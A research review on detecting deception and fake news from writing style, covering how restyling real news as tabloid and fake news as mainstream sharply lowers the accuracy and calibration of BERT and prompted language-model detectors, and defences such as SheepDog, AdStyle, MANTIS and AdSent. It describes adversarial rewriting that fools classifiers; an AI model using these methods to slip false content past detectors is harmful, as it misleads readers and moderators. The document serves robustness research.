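Style would be a reliable cue for detecting lies if liars wrote differently from honest people whatever the subject. In *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings*, Gröndahl and Asokan (2019) reviewed research on deception in many kinds of text, including company e-mails, dating profiles, fraudulent scientific papers, fake hotel reviews and opinions on abortion. They found no evidence that any stylistic sign of deception holds across subjects.

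Many studies did find cues, but the cues often contradicted each other. Five of the papers linked deception to frequent use of first-person pronouns such as "I", and four linked it to rare use. Gröndahl and Asokan suggest an explanation for both results. Liars often lack first-hand experience of what they describe, which may lead them to avoid a personal account, but they also want to persuade, and a personal account is persuasive. Fake hotel reviews tend to contain more first-person pronouns than honest ones, perhaps because the reviewer has to pretend to have stayed there.

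Emotional language was the most widely reported cue, appearing in nine papers, but whether it was positive or negative depended on the liar's aim. Ott and colleagues found more positive words in fake reviews that praised a hotel and more negative words in fake reviews that criticised one. Larcker and Zakolyukina studied what executives said about their companies' finances and found that deceptive finance chiefs used more words expressing certainty, while deceptive chief executives used more expressing hesitation.

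A detector can still do well on one kind of text. Ott and colleagues correctly classified 89.8 percent of their positive hotel reviews as fake or honest. But if such a detector has learned that "I" suggests a lie, any collection in which liars avoid the word will mislead it. This is the reversed case of the two-cue model, and it arises without anyone rewriting a text.

The review compares studies that measured different features in different ways, which could explain some of the contradictions. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, tested the same set of cues on seven collections of texts, three of which they gathered themselves. For two of these three, each participant chose a statement they firmly believed, such as that camels store fat in their humps, then wrote one argument for it and one for the opposite. An argument counted as deceptive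 if its writer did not believe it, whether or not it was true.

None of the cues had a statistically significant correlation with deception in these three collections. In the other four, some did, but the correlations were weak and the cues differed between collections. A higher score for how "authentic" a text sounds correlated with honesty in two collections of opinions, but with deception in a collection of everyday statements and another of weekly plans. Velutharambath and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on each English collection. It reached an F1 of nearly 0.8 on one of the opinion collections but stayed close to chance on the collection they had built themselves. They conclude that earlier successes probably reflect how researchers collected the texts.

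All seven collections involve low stakes, and the new English one has only 804 texts. Lies told in court or to investors might leave clearer traces. The results also concern deception, but people can spread a false story they sincerely believe, so even a reliable sign of lying would miss some fake news.

Any link a fake-news detector learns between sensational writing and falsehood comes from its training articles. That link may reflect the house style of a few unreliable outlets, and may be weaker or absent elsewhere. A detector that relies on it will tend to miss false stories written in a restrained style and flag true ones written in a sensational style. Testing on more articles from the same outlets will not reveal the problem, because the link holds there too.

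Gröndahl and Asokan accept that style may help detect deception within a single subject area, especially when combined with information about a user's behavior. They recommend comparing the content of different texts to detect deception more generally. For example, a program can compare a comment with the news article it cites to identify internet trolls, since a troll may misrepresent the article even in a calmly worded comment.

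## Do large language models have the same weakness?

Some large language models do have the same weakness. When Wu, Guo and Hooi reversed the styles of real and fake news, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-13B mostly lost more F1 than BERT. In 2026, three later models scored below chance on the same articles. But eleven recent models that checked scientific claims against a table or figure kept nearly all their accuracy when the wording changed. Apparently no one has published a test of reversed news styles on the strongest current models.

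### GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 on reversed styles

Wu, Guo and Hooi also tested three language models that, unlike the detectors, were not trained on the news collections. They prompted each model to answer "Real" or "Fake" and then explain why. The table shows macro F1 in percent before and after GPT-3.5 rewrote real news in the style of the National Enquirer and fake news in the style of CNN.

| Model | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
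|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 69.61 → 42.13 | 56.30 → 39.59 | 79.97 → 59.63 |
| InstructGPT | 64.59 → 43.90 | 50.38 → 41.25 | 68.16 → 56.77 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 63.15 → 33.24 | 53.54 → 25.79 | 70.97 → 32.64 |
| BERT, for comparison | 84.99 → 72.31 | 74.50 → 68.98 | 80.96 → 56.35 |

GPT-3.5 lost 27.48 points on PolitiFact, more than twice as many as BERT. On LUN it lost 20.34 points, fewer than BERT, and ended with a slightly higher score. Unlike GPT-3.5, BERT had been trained on LUN's own articles, whose styles differ strongly between real and fake news.

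LLaMA2-13B lost 38.33 points on LUN, a relative loss of 54 percent. The loss in points is the source of the paper's figure of "up to 38%", which later papers repeat as a result about fake-news detectors in general. However, LLaMA2-13B was a prompted model that was already 10 points behind BERT. Among the trained detectors, the largest loss was 31.83 points, by a fine-tuned model called KPT. KPT's relative loss is also 38 percent, so the two figures are easy to confuse.

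LLaMA2-13B's macro F1 was below 33.3 percent on all three collections, though only just on PolitiFact and LUN. A detector that gives every article the same label would score 33.3 percent. LLaMA2-13B therefore got more than half of the articles wrong, which suggests that it used style as evidence.

Neither a few examples nor fine-tuning solved the problem. Including four labelled articles in the prompt raised GPT-3.5's F1 on the restyled articles by less than 2 points. Fine-tuning LLaMA2-13B on the original training articles raised its F1 to 47.83 percent on GossipCop but only 34.31 percent on LUN.

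### Confident errors in three later models

In November 2026, Singh and colleagues published results for LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on all four publisher-style test sets. These open models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and again none had been trained for the task. The prompt offered "real" and "fake" as options A and B, in an order that varied between articles, and the model answered with one letter.

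Singh and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, the answers to which it assigns a probability of 90 percent are right about 90 percent of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into ten groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

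where nₘ is the number of answers in group m and n is the total. Zero is perfect. The table gives accuracy in percent and ECE in points. The averages for restyled articles are calculated from the reported ratios and differences.

| Model | Dataset | Original accuracy | Average of four restyled sets | Worst restyled set | Original ECE | Average restyled ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | PolitiFact | 74.4 | 44.9 | 33.3 | 12.0 | 38.6 |
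| | GossipCop | 59.6 | 36.7 | 32.8 | 17.3 | 45.1 |
| | LUN | 86.9 | 48.6 | 37.1 | 1.6 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PolitiFact | 76.7 | 43.3 | 32.2 | 18.2 | 53.5 |
| | GossipCop | 62.3 | 36.2 | 31.4 | 28.9 | 55.8 |
| | LUN | 88.7 | 53.3 | 40.7 | 7.0 | 40.3 |
| Mistral-7B | PolitiFact | 74.4 | 51.6 | 36.7 | 7.5 | 33.0 |
| | GossipCop | 58.5 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 17.6 | 40.4 |
| | LUN | 77.3 | 50.6 | 40.3 | 4.8 | 30.2 |

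On LUN, LLaMA's accuracy fell from 86.9 to 37.1 percent on the worst restyled set. If its confidence on restyled articles erred only by being too high, that confidence averaged about 82 percent over the four sets, compared with roughly 87 percent on the originals. Confidence would then have fallen by about 5 points while average accuracy fell by 38, and an editor who reviewed only the uncertain answers would miss most of the errors.

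To see where the confidence comes from, Singh and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens. A language model processes text in layers, 32 of them in LLaMA-3-8B, and normally converts only the last layer's numbers into probabilities for the next word. The logit lens applies that final conversion after every layer, which gives a provisional answer and confidence level each time. On original articles, the answer emerged around layer 22. The model then became overconfident for a few layers, and the final layers brought its confidence back down. On restyled articles, the final layers largely failed to make this correction. Because the logit lens only reads the layers, it can locate the failure but can't identify its cause.

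Singh and colleagues also tested the tone rewrites, in which real and fake articles receive the same tone. Across all models and datasets, objective and neutral versions changed ECE by between −2.6 and +10.0 points. Sensational and emotional versions raised it by 21.6 to 40.4 points and cut accuracy to between 58 and 83 percent of its original level.

The publisher sets also suggest that much of the drop in accuracy comes from real news in a tabloid style. LLaMA's accuracy on LUN was about 37 percent when the real articles imitated the National Enquirer, but about 59 percent when they imitated The Sun. Whether the fake articles imitated CNN or The New York Times made little difference. Real articles are half of the test set, so the 22-point gap means that LLaMA's error rate on them was about 44 percentage points higher in the National Enquirer's style.

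This could also explain the below-chance scores. LLaMA would score 37.1 percent if it called every tabloid version of a real article fake and still caught 74 percent of the fakes. Singh and colleagues do not report results for each class, so it is unclear whether LLaMA mainly misjudged real articles or reversed its judgments and accepted most fakes too. Some errors on real news may also be reasonable if GPT-3.5 invented details when it imitated a tabloid.

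Singh and colleagues mention two limits besides the possibility that GPT-3.5's sensational articles resemble one another. The PolitiFact test set is so small that LLaMA's 33.3 percent there has a margin of error of about 10 points. The sensational rewrites might also be so unusual that they would confuse the models on any task. Singh and colleagues say the most important experiment still to do is to test this by asking the same models for the topic of the same rewrites.

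### An emotional tone makes news look fake

*Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* reports results for each class, which the calibration study does not, but it tests changes of sentiment rather than style. The researchers had a language model rewrite news articles with a positive, negative or neutral sentiment and told it not to change any facts. They then asked LLaMA-3.1-8B, without training it for the task, whether each version was real or fake. The table is calculated from their counts for GossipCop, which has 792 test articles in each class.

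| Version | Real articles called fake (%) | Fake articles called fake (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.1 | 33.7 | 56.8 |
| Positive | 50.6 | 55.3 | 52.3 |
| Negative | 54.4 | 63.8 | 54.7 |
| Neutral | 20.5 | 25.4 | 52.5 |

Positive and negative versions both made LLaMA much more likely to answer "fake", whether or not the article was fake. Neutral versions made it miss more of the fakes. The effect depended on whether the article had an emotional tone at all, whereas the researchers had expected negative articles to look fake and positive ones to look real.

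The change in accuracy understates the effect on LLaMA. It changed its answer on 40 percent of the articles when given the negative versions, but its accuracy fell by only 2 points because its new correct answers on fake news nearly offset its new errors on real news.

In the main test, the researchers gave real news a negative tone and fake news a positive one. LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B lost only 4 to 5 points of F1, while a fine-tuned RoBERTa lost 21.5 on PolitiFact and 16.1 on GossipCop. The smaller drop is only a weak advantage for the prompted models, because their original F1 on GossipCop was 54 and 47 percent, which left little room to fall. LLaMA was also more likely to label an article fake when its tone was either positive or negative, so the positive tone helped it detect fake articles and offset some of its errors on real ones.

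The labels are also less certain for the negative versions. One expert compared ten rewrites of each kind with the originals. All ten neutral versions kept the facts, but only seven of the negative ones did, mostly because the language model had altered quotations.

### Claims with the evidence attached

The most favourable evidence comes from Wu, Ho and colleagues' October 2026 study of scientific claims. They tested eleven open models that can process images, with 2 to 38 billion parameters, from the Gemma 4, GLM-4.6V, InternVL3, Kimi-VL and Qwen3-VL families. Each claim appears twice in the data, once with a table or figure that supports it and once with an altered version that refutes it. The models reasoned step by step before answering, and the researchers ran each question ten times.

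Correcting the grammar, improving the flow or changing the tone hardly affected the results. The largest drop in F1 for any model and instruction was 3.4 points, when Qwen3-VL-32B judged claims rewritten to impress reviewers. A stricter measure, paired accuracy, counts a claim as correct only if the model is right about both versions of the evidence. On this measure, Gemma-4-31B's score fell from 61.0 to 55.7 percent when the claims were rewritten to sound more cautious.

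Some of the stability is uninformative, because not every model could do the task. A program that always answered "supported" would have an F1 of 66.7 percent here and a paired accuracy of zero. InternVL3-2B scored 65.8 and 4.1 percent on the original claims. Rewording cannot lower the scores of a model much if it already answers "supported" almost every time. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-VL-32B, which had the highest F1 on those claims, both showed small but statistically significant losses.

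The models' probabilities shifted more consistently than their answers. Wu, Ho and colleagues defined the probability of support as the share of the ten runs that ended in "supported". A cautious tone raised this probability in all eleven models, by 2 to 6 points with supporting evidence and by 2 to 9 points with refuting evidence. Most probabilities were close to 0 or 100 percent, so these shifts seldom changed the majority answer.

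It can be rational to accept a cautious claim more readily, because more tables are consistent with "approximately 46.6%" than with "46.6%". Wu, Ho and colleagues checked whether this explained the shifts for Qwen3-VL-8B by leaving out rewrites that put a hedging word before a number or comparison. The shifts remained almost as large, at 5.5 instead of 6.2 points with supporting evidence and 4.4 instead of 4.5 with refuting evidence. Other changes of content could still contribute. In one of their examples, the claim that a model "excelled in Writing" was rewritten to say that it "attains peak performance on writing tasks", and Qwen3-VL-8B's probability of support fell from 90 percent to zero. The new claim is stronger, so Qwen3-VL-8B may have been right to reject it.

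### Why the results differ

The experiments in the table differ in several ways at once. The last row is the persuasion experiment by Leite and colleagues, which used RoBERTa and fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B as classifiers.

| Test | Language models | Evidence supplied | Styles of the two classes | Reasoning before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher styles | GPT-3.5, InstructGPT, LLaMA2-13B, LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B | None | Opposite | No |
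| Sentiment of news | LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | None | Same or opposite | No |
| Scientific claims | Eleven models with 2 to 38 billion parameters | Table or figure | Same | Yes |
| Persuasive claims | LLaMA-3-8B, Mistral-7B | None, or Wikipedia text | Same | No |

Evidence does not always protect a model, so missing evidence may not fully explain the weakness. In the persuasion experiment, the average rewrite could do more harm when the classifiers had the correct Wikipedia passages than when they had only the claim. Leite and colleagues explain that the most damaging techniques removed concrete information and made the claims ambiguous, which left less to compare with the evidence. The harm therefore came partly from lost content. A plain conversational rewrite, which is closer to a pure change of style, did less harm.

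The way the tests assign styles probably matters at least as much. In the publisher test, every article gets the style that suggests the wrong label. In the claims test, the same reworded sentence appears with supporting and with refuting evidence. If caution makes a model answer "supported" more often, it gains accuracy on one half of the data and loses it on the other, much as LLaMA-3.1-8B did on emotional news. This is why Gemma-4-31B's F1 fell by only 1.8 points under a cautious tone while its paired accuracy fell by 5.3. The claims test also used milder rewrites.

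Newer training alone is a less convincing explanation, since the claims test includes models with only 2 billion parameters, whose scores were stable partly because they were poor. Reasoning before answering could help, but neither experiment compares the same model with and without it. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving one model the same tabloid-style articles with and without a reliable report of the event, and letting it reason in half of the cases.

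### Tests on newer commercial models

*Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on real articles from GossipCop. The articles included 1,421 pieces of celebrity gossip and 379 of hard news, such as reports on court cases. Lai then had DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite 50 of the gossip articles in a hard-news style. If the models distrusted gossip because of its style, the rewrites should have looked more credible to them.

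| Model | Gossip called fake (%) | Hard news called fake (%) | Of 50 gossip articles, called fake before rewriting | Called fake after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5 | 7.4 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9 | 12.1 | 11 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 rated real gossip as less credible than real hard news, and a sober style did not raise the gossip's ratings. Lai concludes that style alone does not explain the lower ratings. In explaining their errors, the models often cited the difficulty of verifying claims about private life or treated entertainment journalism as generally unreliable.

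The rewriting test is small and noisy. GPT-5.2 changed two answers from "fake" to "real" and seven from "real" to "fake". If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18 percent of the time. The models' answers also vary without any rewriting. When Lai reran DeepSeek-V3.2 on the 249 gossip articles it had labeled fake, it labeled 94 of them real. The rewrites were also 40 percent shorter on average, so they had lost detail as well as gossip style.

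Lai also made sensational articles sober, a change that did little harm to the smaller models. Singh and colleagues found large losses in the opposite direction, when articles became sensational. The low error rates of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash are encouraging, since they accepted almost all the real gossip in its original style. But Lai does not report how many fake articles these two models caught, and a model that labeled everything real would make no errors in this test. The articles are also several years old, so the models' training data may have included evidence that the stories were true.

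Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2026), in *Many Ways to Be Fake*, tested the opposite error, failing to recognise fake news, with 6,798 fake articles written by language models. Some imitated the style of an established news outlet. In one half of the collection, GPT-4o recognised 12.4 percent of these imitations as fake, GPT-5.1 recognised 61.6 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash, set to reason at medium length, recognised 74.9 percent. For stories that a language model had made up on a given topic, the figures were 10.4, 73.5 and 91.5 percent.

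The newer models were far better at catching fakes, but they still missed more of the imitations than of the simple inventions. Reasoning raised Gemini 3 Flash's score on the imitations from 66.9 to 74.9 percent, but raised GPT-5.1's by only 2 points. The collection contains no real articles, so some of the improvement over GPT-4o could come from a greater tendency to answer "fake".

The imitations may have been harder to catch for reasons other than style. A different language model wrote them from an existing news report, so they may also contain more true information. A later editing step by Wang, Koneru and colleagues offers a closer comparison. A language model revised each story in one of four ways, and Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.1 were both worse at recognising stories revised to sound more journalistic than stories given invented authorities or extra background. But adding true facts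 also made stories harder to recognise, and each kind of revision was applied to different stories. One could isolate the effect of style by running both models on the first draft of each story and on its journalistic version.

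## What makes a classifier less sensitive to style?

Training a classifier on restyled copies of its own training texts makes it less sensitive to style if the copies vary enough. The best-documented method, SheepDog, raised RoBERTa's F1 on restyled LUN articles from 52 to 86 percent without lowering its score on unaltered ones. The gains on other news collections were much smaller. Researchers have also tried rewriting every text in a neutral style before classifying it and using evidence other than the text.

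### How SheepDog works

SheepDog, the fake-news detector by Wu, Guo and Hooi, is a RoBERTa classifier with an unusual training procedure:

1. GPT-3.5 rewrites each training article twice, once in a reliable-sounding tone (objective or neutral) and once in an unreliable-sounding one (emotional or sensational). The choice within each pair is random.
2. RoBERTa processes the original and both rewrites and predicts for each whether it is real or fake.
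3. A news loss penalises wrong predictions on the original.
4. A style loss penalises any difference between the prediction for the original and those for the rewrites.
5. A third loss penalises wrong predictions about why an article is fake.

The style loss is

L_style = ½ [KL(y_R, y) + KL(y_F, y)],

where y is the prediction for the original, y_R the one for the reliable-sounding rewrite and y_F the one for the unreliable-sounding rewrite. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p, q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose the classifier gives the original a 90 percent probability of being fake. A rewrite with 80 percent adds about 0.04 to the sum in brackets, and one with 50 percent adds about 0.51.

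A classifier that gave every article the same probability would have a style loss of zero, so training also needs the news loss. SheepDog simply adds up the three losses.

The third loss trains RoBERTa to predict why an article is fake, using labels from GPT-3.5. For each fake article, GPT-3.5 chooses from four reasons: a lack of credible sources, false or misleading information, biased opinion, and inconsistency with reputable sources. Real articles never get any of the four, so the reasons largely repeat the label "fake".

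The table shows macro F1 in percent. The restyled scores are ranges over the four publisher-style test sets.

| Dataset | RoBERTa, original | RoBERTa, restyled | SheepDog, original | SheepDog, restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 87.40 | 74.95–78.28 | 88.39 | 79.89–82.36 |
| GossipCop | 74.05 | 70.47–72.56 | 75.75 | 74.38–75.95 |
| LUN | 82.12 | 52.47–69.46 | 93.04 | 85.63–88.32 |

SheepDog also did better on ordinary articles, by 11 points on LUN. Wu, Guo and Hooi attribute this to LUN's training and test articles coming from different publishers, so learning publishers' styles doesn't help a detector in the test. But they also say they split LUN at random, which would normally put articles from the same publisher in both sets. The extra wordings may also have helped just by adding training text.

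### Which part of SheepDog does the work?

Wu, Guo and Hooi removed parts of SheepDog and tested each version on the articles that imitate the National Enquirer and CNN.

| Version | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SheepDog | 80.99 | 74.45 | 85.63 |
| Without the reasons | 80.73 | 73.74 | 84.83 |
| Without the rewrites and style loss | 76.71 | 70.98 | 53.27 |
| RoBERTa alone | 76.17 | 71.00 | 52.47 |

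The reasons add less than one point. Almost all the benefit comes from the rewrites and the style loss, but the experiment removed these together, so it doesn't show whether the style loss is necessary.

A consistency loss is not enough by itself. UDA, another method in the same experiment, trains BERT to give the same prediction for a text and its back-translation, which changes the wording but little of the style. On the restyled LUN articles, UDA raised BERT's F1 from 56 to 62 percent, while SheepDog's training raised it to 80.

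SheepDog's robustness also depends partly on how well the styles in its training data match the styles it is tested on. It scored about 86 percent on restyled LUN articles when the unreliable-sounding training copies were all "sensational", but 77 percent when they were all "emotionally triggering". The sensational copies were probably closer to the tabloid style of the test articles.

SheepDog depends less on which model does the rewriting. When it was trained with LLaMA2-13B instead of GPT-3.5, it scored 80.8, 74.0 and 81.9 percent on the same test sets, which GPT-3.5 had written. These scores were 4 points lower on LUN and less than 1 point lower on the others than with GPT-3.5 in training.

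### Restyled copies without a consistency loss

The simplest alternative is to add restyled copies to the training data with their original labels. Wu, Guo and Hooi did this with LLaMA2-13B. The copies raised its F1 on restyled articles by about 8 points on each dataset compared with fine-tuning on the original articles alone, but only to 44 percent on PolitiFact, 56 on GossipCop and 42 on LUN.

AdStyle, the method by Park and colleagues that searches for confusing instructions, gets better results without a consistency loss. In each of its ten training rounds, a language model proposes 30 instructions. The program tries them on 30 articles, selects three, and uses those to produce new copies of the whole training set. The instructions become stranger than those a person would likely choose, such as one that asks for "a cryptic and enigmatic tone".

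On restyled PolitiFact articles, AdStyle reached an average AUC of 0.940, compared with 0.901 for SheepDog and 0.855 for an ordinary detector. On GossipCop it was only slightly ahead of SheepDog (0.872 against 0.867). Its advantage was largest with little training data. With a tenth of the PolitiFact training data, AdStyle scored 0.783 and SheepDog 0.653. AdStyle did not reduce performance on the original PolitiFact articles, where it scored 0.946, compared with 0.936 for the ordinary detector.

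Park and colleagues also tested the detectors on PolitiFact test articles restyled by Gemini-Pro, which had written none of the training copies. AdStyle had an AUC of 0.912, SheepDog 0.890 and the ordinary detector 0.831. The protection thus carried over to a new rewriting model, with a small loss.

Most of the work in AdStyle is rewriting. It applies three instructions in each of ten rounds, which produces 30 copies of every training article, or about 190,000 rewrites for GossipCop. Rewriting the same articles in all four of SheepDog's tones would take about 25,000.

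*MANTIS* (2026) describes a cheaper way to find difficult copies. GPT-5-mini writes six versions of each training article in advance: mainstream and tabloid, neutral and emotional, and two that present the story either as public information or as something to attract attention. At each training step, the program selects the version v* on which the detector currently does worst and minimises

L = λ × loss(original) + (1 − λ) × loss(v*),

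where λ is about 0.7. The detector is a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B.

The researchers tested it on three new rewrites per article: one changed the style, one the emotion and one the presentation. The table shows the percentage of correctly classified articles for which at least one rewrite fooled the detector.

| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 17.09 | 15.65 |
| SheepDog | 16.46 | 8.61 |
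| Llama-3.1-8B, original articles only | 11.84 | 9.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, originals and a random copy | 9.83 | 8.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, originals and the hardest copy (MANTIS) | 7.51 | 5.06 |

Training on random restyled copies hardly helped on GossipCop, but training on the hardest ones cut failures almost in half. The hardest copies also slightly raised F1 on ordinary articles in both datasets, compared with training on the originals alone. But much of MANTIS's lead over RoBERTa comes from its larger model, since Llama trained without restyled copies was already about as robust as SheepDog on GossipCop and more robust on PolitiFact.

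This retest is less favourable to SheepDog than the original experiment. On the restyled PolitiFact articles, SheepDog's F1 was 79.8 percent and ordinary RoBERTa's was 81.5 percent. That difference is only one or two of the 90 test articles, but there is no sign that SheepDog helped. The new rewrites were also milder. GPT-5-mini was instructed not to exaggerate or add anything, and two annotators found that 58 of 60 rewrites preserved the claims.

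On the older publisher-style articles, which GPT-3.5 wrote, MANTIS scored between 82.0 and 88.6 percent on PolitiFact, higher than SheepDog on all four sets. But it scored 93.5 before restyling, so its largest loss was 11.6 points, about the same as unprotected RoBERTa's. A detector can therefore score high after restyling because it is better overall, even if it is no less sensitive to style.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, used three other kinds of copies: paraphrases, factual summaries and versions with neutral sentiment. They report that these improved five detectors across 16 collections, while three general methods for removing bias gave little protection. When they tied a formal or informal tone to the label in training and reversed the link in the test, BERT's average accuracy fell from 78.1 to 8.8 percent, and the three methods reached only 9 to 15 percent.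 A summary might help because it removes most of the original style, but it can also remove content that a classifier needs.

### Rewriting every text in a neutral style

Another approach is to remove the style before classification. AdSent, the detector from *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, has a language model rewrite every training article with neutral sentiment, then fine-tunes LLaMA-3.1-8B on the neutral versions. It rewrites each new article the same way before classifying it.

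AdSent's F1 was 87.8 percent on neutral versions of PolitiFact articles and about 78 percent on neutral versions of GossipCop articles. SheepDog scored 83.0 and 39.6 percent. On GossipCop, SheepDog recognised only 7 percent of the neutral real articles as real, although "neutral" was one of its training tones. Resistance to one language model's neutral style evidently does not guarantee resistance to another's. The MANTIS retest could have missed this weakness because it neutralised only fake articles, so a classifier that labelled neutral articles fake would still have been correct.

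AdSent also did well on publisher styles, which it was not trained on. It scored between 84.4 and 87.7 percent on the four PolitiFact sets, compared with 79.9 to 82.4 percent for SheepDog. Both scored 89.9 percent on the original articles. But AdSent is built on a much larger model, which probably explains part of its lead. In the *MANTIS* experiments, AdSent's F1 on GossipCop fell from 78.3 to 73.5 percent when the writing style changed, below the 75.3 percent that Llama fine-tuned only on original articles scored on the same rewrites.

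Rewriting each incoming article takes a lot of computing time. On a Chinese test collection of 1,350 articles, AdSent needed 14.0 hours on a graphics processor, while MANTIS needed 0.17. If the rewriting model drops a fact, the classifier can't use it.

O'Brien, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting*, left the classifier unchanged and rewrote the incoming texts. They showed a language model some of the classifier's training texts and asked it to rewrite each new text in the same style. They then ran the classifier on the original and several rewrites and combined the predictions.

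For BERT, this raised accuracy on texts from unfamiliar sources by 5.12 points for sentiment and 7.18 for toxicity. For news topics, where the test consisted of AG's News articles restyled as social media posts, accuracy rose by only 1.15 points. Only the news test isolates style, so most of the benefit may come from handling other differences between collections. Average accuracy on familiar texts did not fall. However, the instruction allowed the language model to change details "if necessary", which would be risky in fact-checking.

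To save computing, O'Brien and colleagues rewrote only texts on which the classifier was uncertain, which cut rewrites by 58 percent. This shortcut may fail on restyled texts. The language models that Singh and colleagues tested on restyled news were often confidently wrong, and if a classifier had the same problem, many of the texts it misclassified would not be rewritten.

### Evidence other than the text

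Rewriting a text cannot change evidence outside it. Katyal (2026) demonstrated this in *Account-history features for social bot detection* with 2,432 Twitter accounts, 43 percent of them bots. One classifier used text features from a profile description and one post, such as length and the number of links and hashtags. Another used the account's age, followers, activity and profile settings, and a third used both sets of features.

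Katyal then edited the bots' posts to resemble human ones by removing excess links, hashtags and mentions, and normalising capitals and punctuation. The table shows F1 scores.

| Classifier | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.733 | 0.644 |
| Account history | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Both | 0.932 | 0.927 |

Editing a post could not change the account-history score, because none of its features come from the post. Account history was also much better evidence than the text before the editing, so replacing the text classifier with it would not have reduced accuracy. Computing the account-history features requires no language model.

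The experiment provides little evidence about BERT or about restyling by a language model, because the text classifier only counted surface features and fixed rules made the edits. The data are from 2017 and 2018, when 46 percent of the human accounts but 1 percent of the bots had a verified badge. Users can now buy the badge, and bot operators can buy old accounts.

Account history is also useful for bot detection because the label describes the account. It does not show whether a particular review is positive, and a fake-news detector that relied on it would miss a false story from an account with a good record.

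For videos, a detector can check the text against the footage. In *Exposing Cross-Modal Consistency for Fake News Detection in Short-Form Videos*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the text of real news videos matched the footage more closely than that of fake ones. Their detector combines such comparisons with neutral, formal and sensational rewrites of the text. Leaving out the rewrites lowered its accuracy from 86.7 to 84.5 percent on Chinese videos and from 85.0 to 80.9 percent on English ones. The test used ordinary videos, so it doesn't measure how well the detector withstands restyling.

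*FactGuard* (2025) argues that training on many styles does not fully remove the influence of style, and proposes basing detection on common sense and the events an article describes. This approach still relies on the text, but it uses content that a faithful rewrite should preserve.

### When should a classifier use style?

Making a classifier ignore style is wrong when style is part of what the label means. In genre classification, SheepDog's style loss would train the classifier to give a recipe and its rewrite as an advertisement the same label. If style alone determined the label, a classifier that ignored style completely could do no better than chance.

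Hyperpartisan news is a less extreme case. Lai cites a 2018 study in which stylistic features distinguished hyperpartisan from mainstream news with an F1 of 0.78, but fake from real news with an F1 of only 0.46. Training a classifier to ignore style would therefore remove much more useful evidence when detecting hyperpartisan news than when detecting fake news.

Normalising the input can also remove style cues that a classifier needs. For example, a program that identifies a writer's native language needs the unusual phrasings that a proofreader would correct. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) studies this loss by having language models edit scientific abstracts, with edits ranging from light proofreading to a full improvement in fluency.

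In other tasks, some changes of style also change the correct label. The training copies for a star-rating classifier, for example, should vary in formality but keep the strength of the opinion, and people should relabel a sample to check that the strength hasn't changed.

### Choosing and checking a method

The table compares the methods. "Ordinary score" means the effect on texts in their original style.

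| Method | Ordinary score | Rewrites for training | Rewrites for each new text | Tested on new styles and rewriting models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SheepDog | Higher than RoBERTa's on all three datasets | 2 per article | None | Both, with mixed results |
| AdStyle | Slightly higher on PolitiFact | 30 per article, plus trials | None | Both |
| MANTIS | Slightly higher than the same model without copies | 6 per article | None | Both |
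| AdSent | Equal to SheepDog's on PolitiFact | 1 per article | 1 | Both |
| Rewriting towards the training style | No average loss | None | Several, or none if the classifier is confident | New styles; training uses no rewriting model |
| Account history | Higher than the text classifier's | None | None | Only edits by fixed rules |

A practitioner should first decide which changes of style should not affect the label, then measure how much those changes reduce the existing classifier's performance. The drop may be too small to justify a defence. RoBERTa, for instance, lost only about 3 points on GossipCop when Wu, Guo and Hooi reversed the styles.

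If a change of style seriously lowers accuracy and the classifier can be retrained, training on restyled copies is the best starting point, because it adds no computation when the classifier is in use. A sensible first test uses a few contrasting styles, including those expected in practice, and compares SheepDog's style loss with MANTIS's selection of the hardest copy. AdStyle's longer search is most attractive when labelled data are scarce. If running an 8-billion-parameter model is practical, it is also worth fine-tuning one on the original texts alone, to see how much the copies add.

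If retraining is impossible, the main option is to rewrite incoming texts before classifying them, though the evidence that this reduces sensitivity to style is weak. If the label concerns an account or a source, its history may be better evidence than any text.

To check the result, the tester should keep at least one style and one rewriting model out of training, and apply the controls for meaning described earlier. For news, the SheepDog data already include four restyled copies of each training article and the four publisher-style test sets, according to Singh and colleagues. GossipCop is better than PolitiFact for a close comparison, because a score of 80 percent has a margin of error of about 2 points on GossipCop and about 8 on PolitiFact.

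The tester should also run the unprotected classifier on the same rewrites and report each classifier's final score and how far it dropped. Separate results for real and fake news would reveal a failure like SheepDog's on neutral real articles.

Finally, if someone could try many rewrites of one text, the tester also needs to search for rewrites that fool the protected classifier. MANTIS failed on 5.06 percent of GossipCop articles after three rewrites, but if tries were independent, the failure rate would rise to 58 percent after 50 rewrites.
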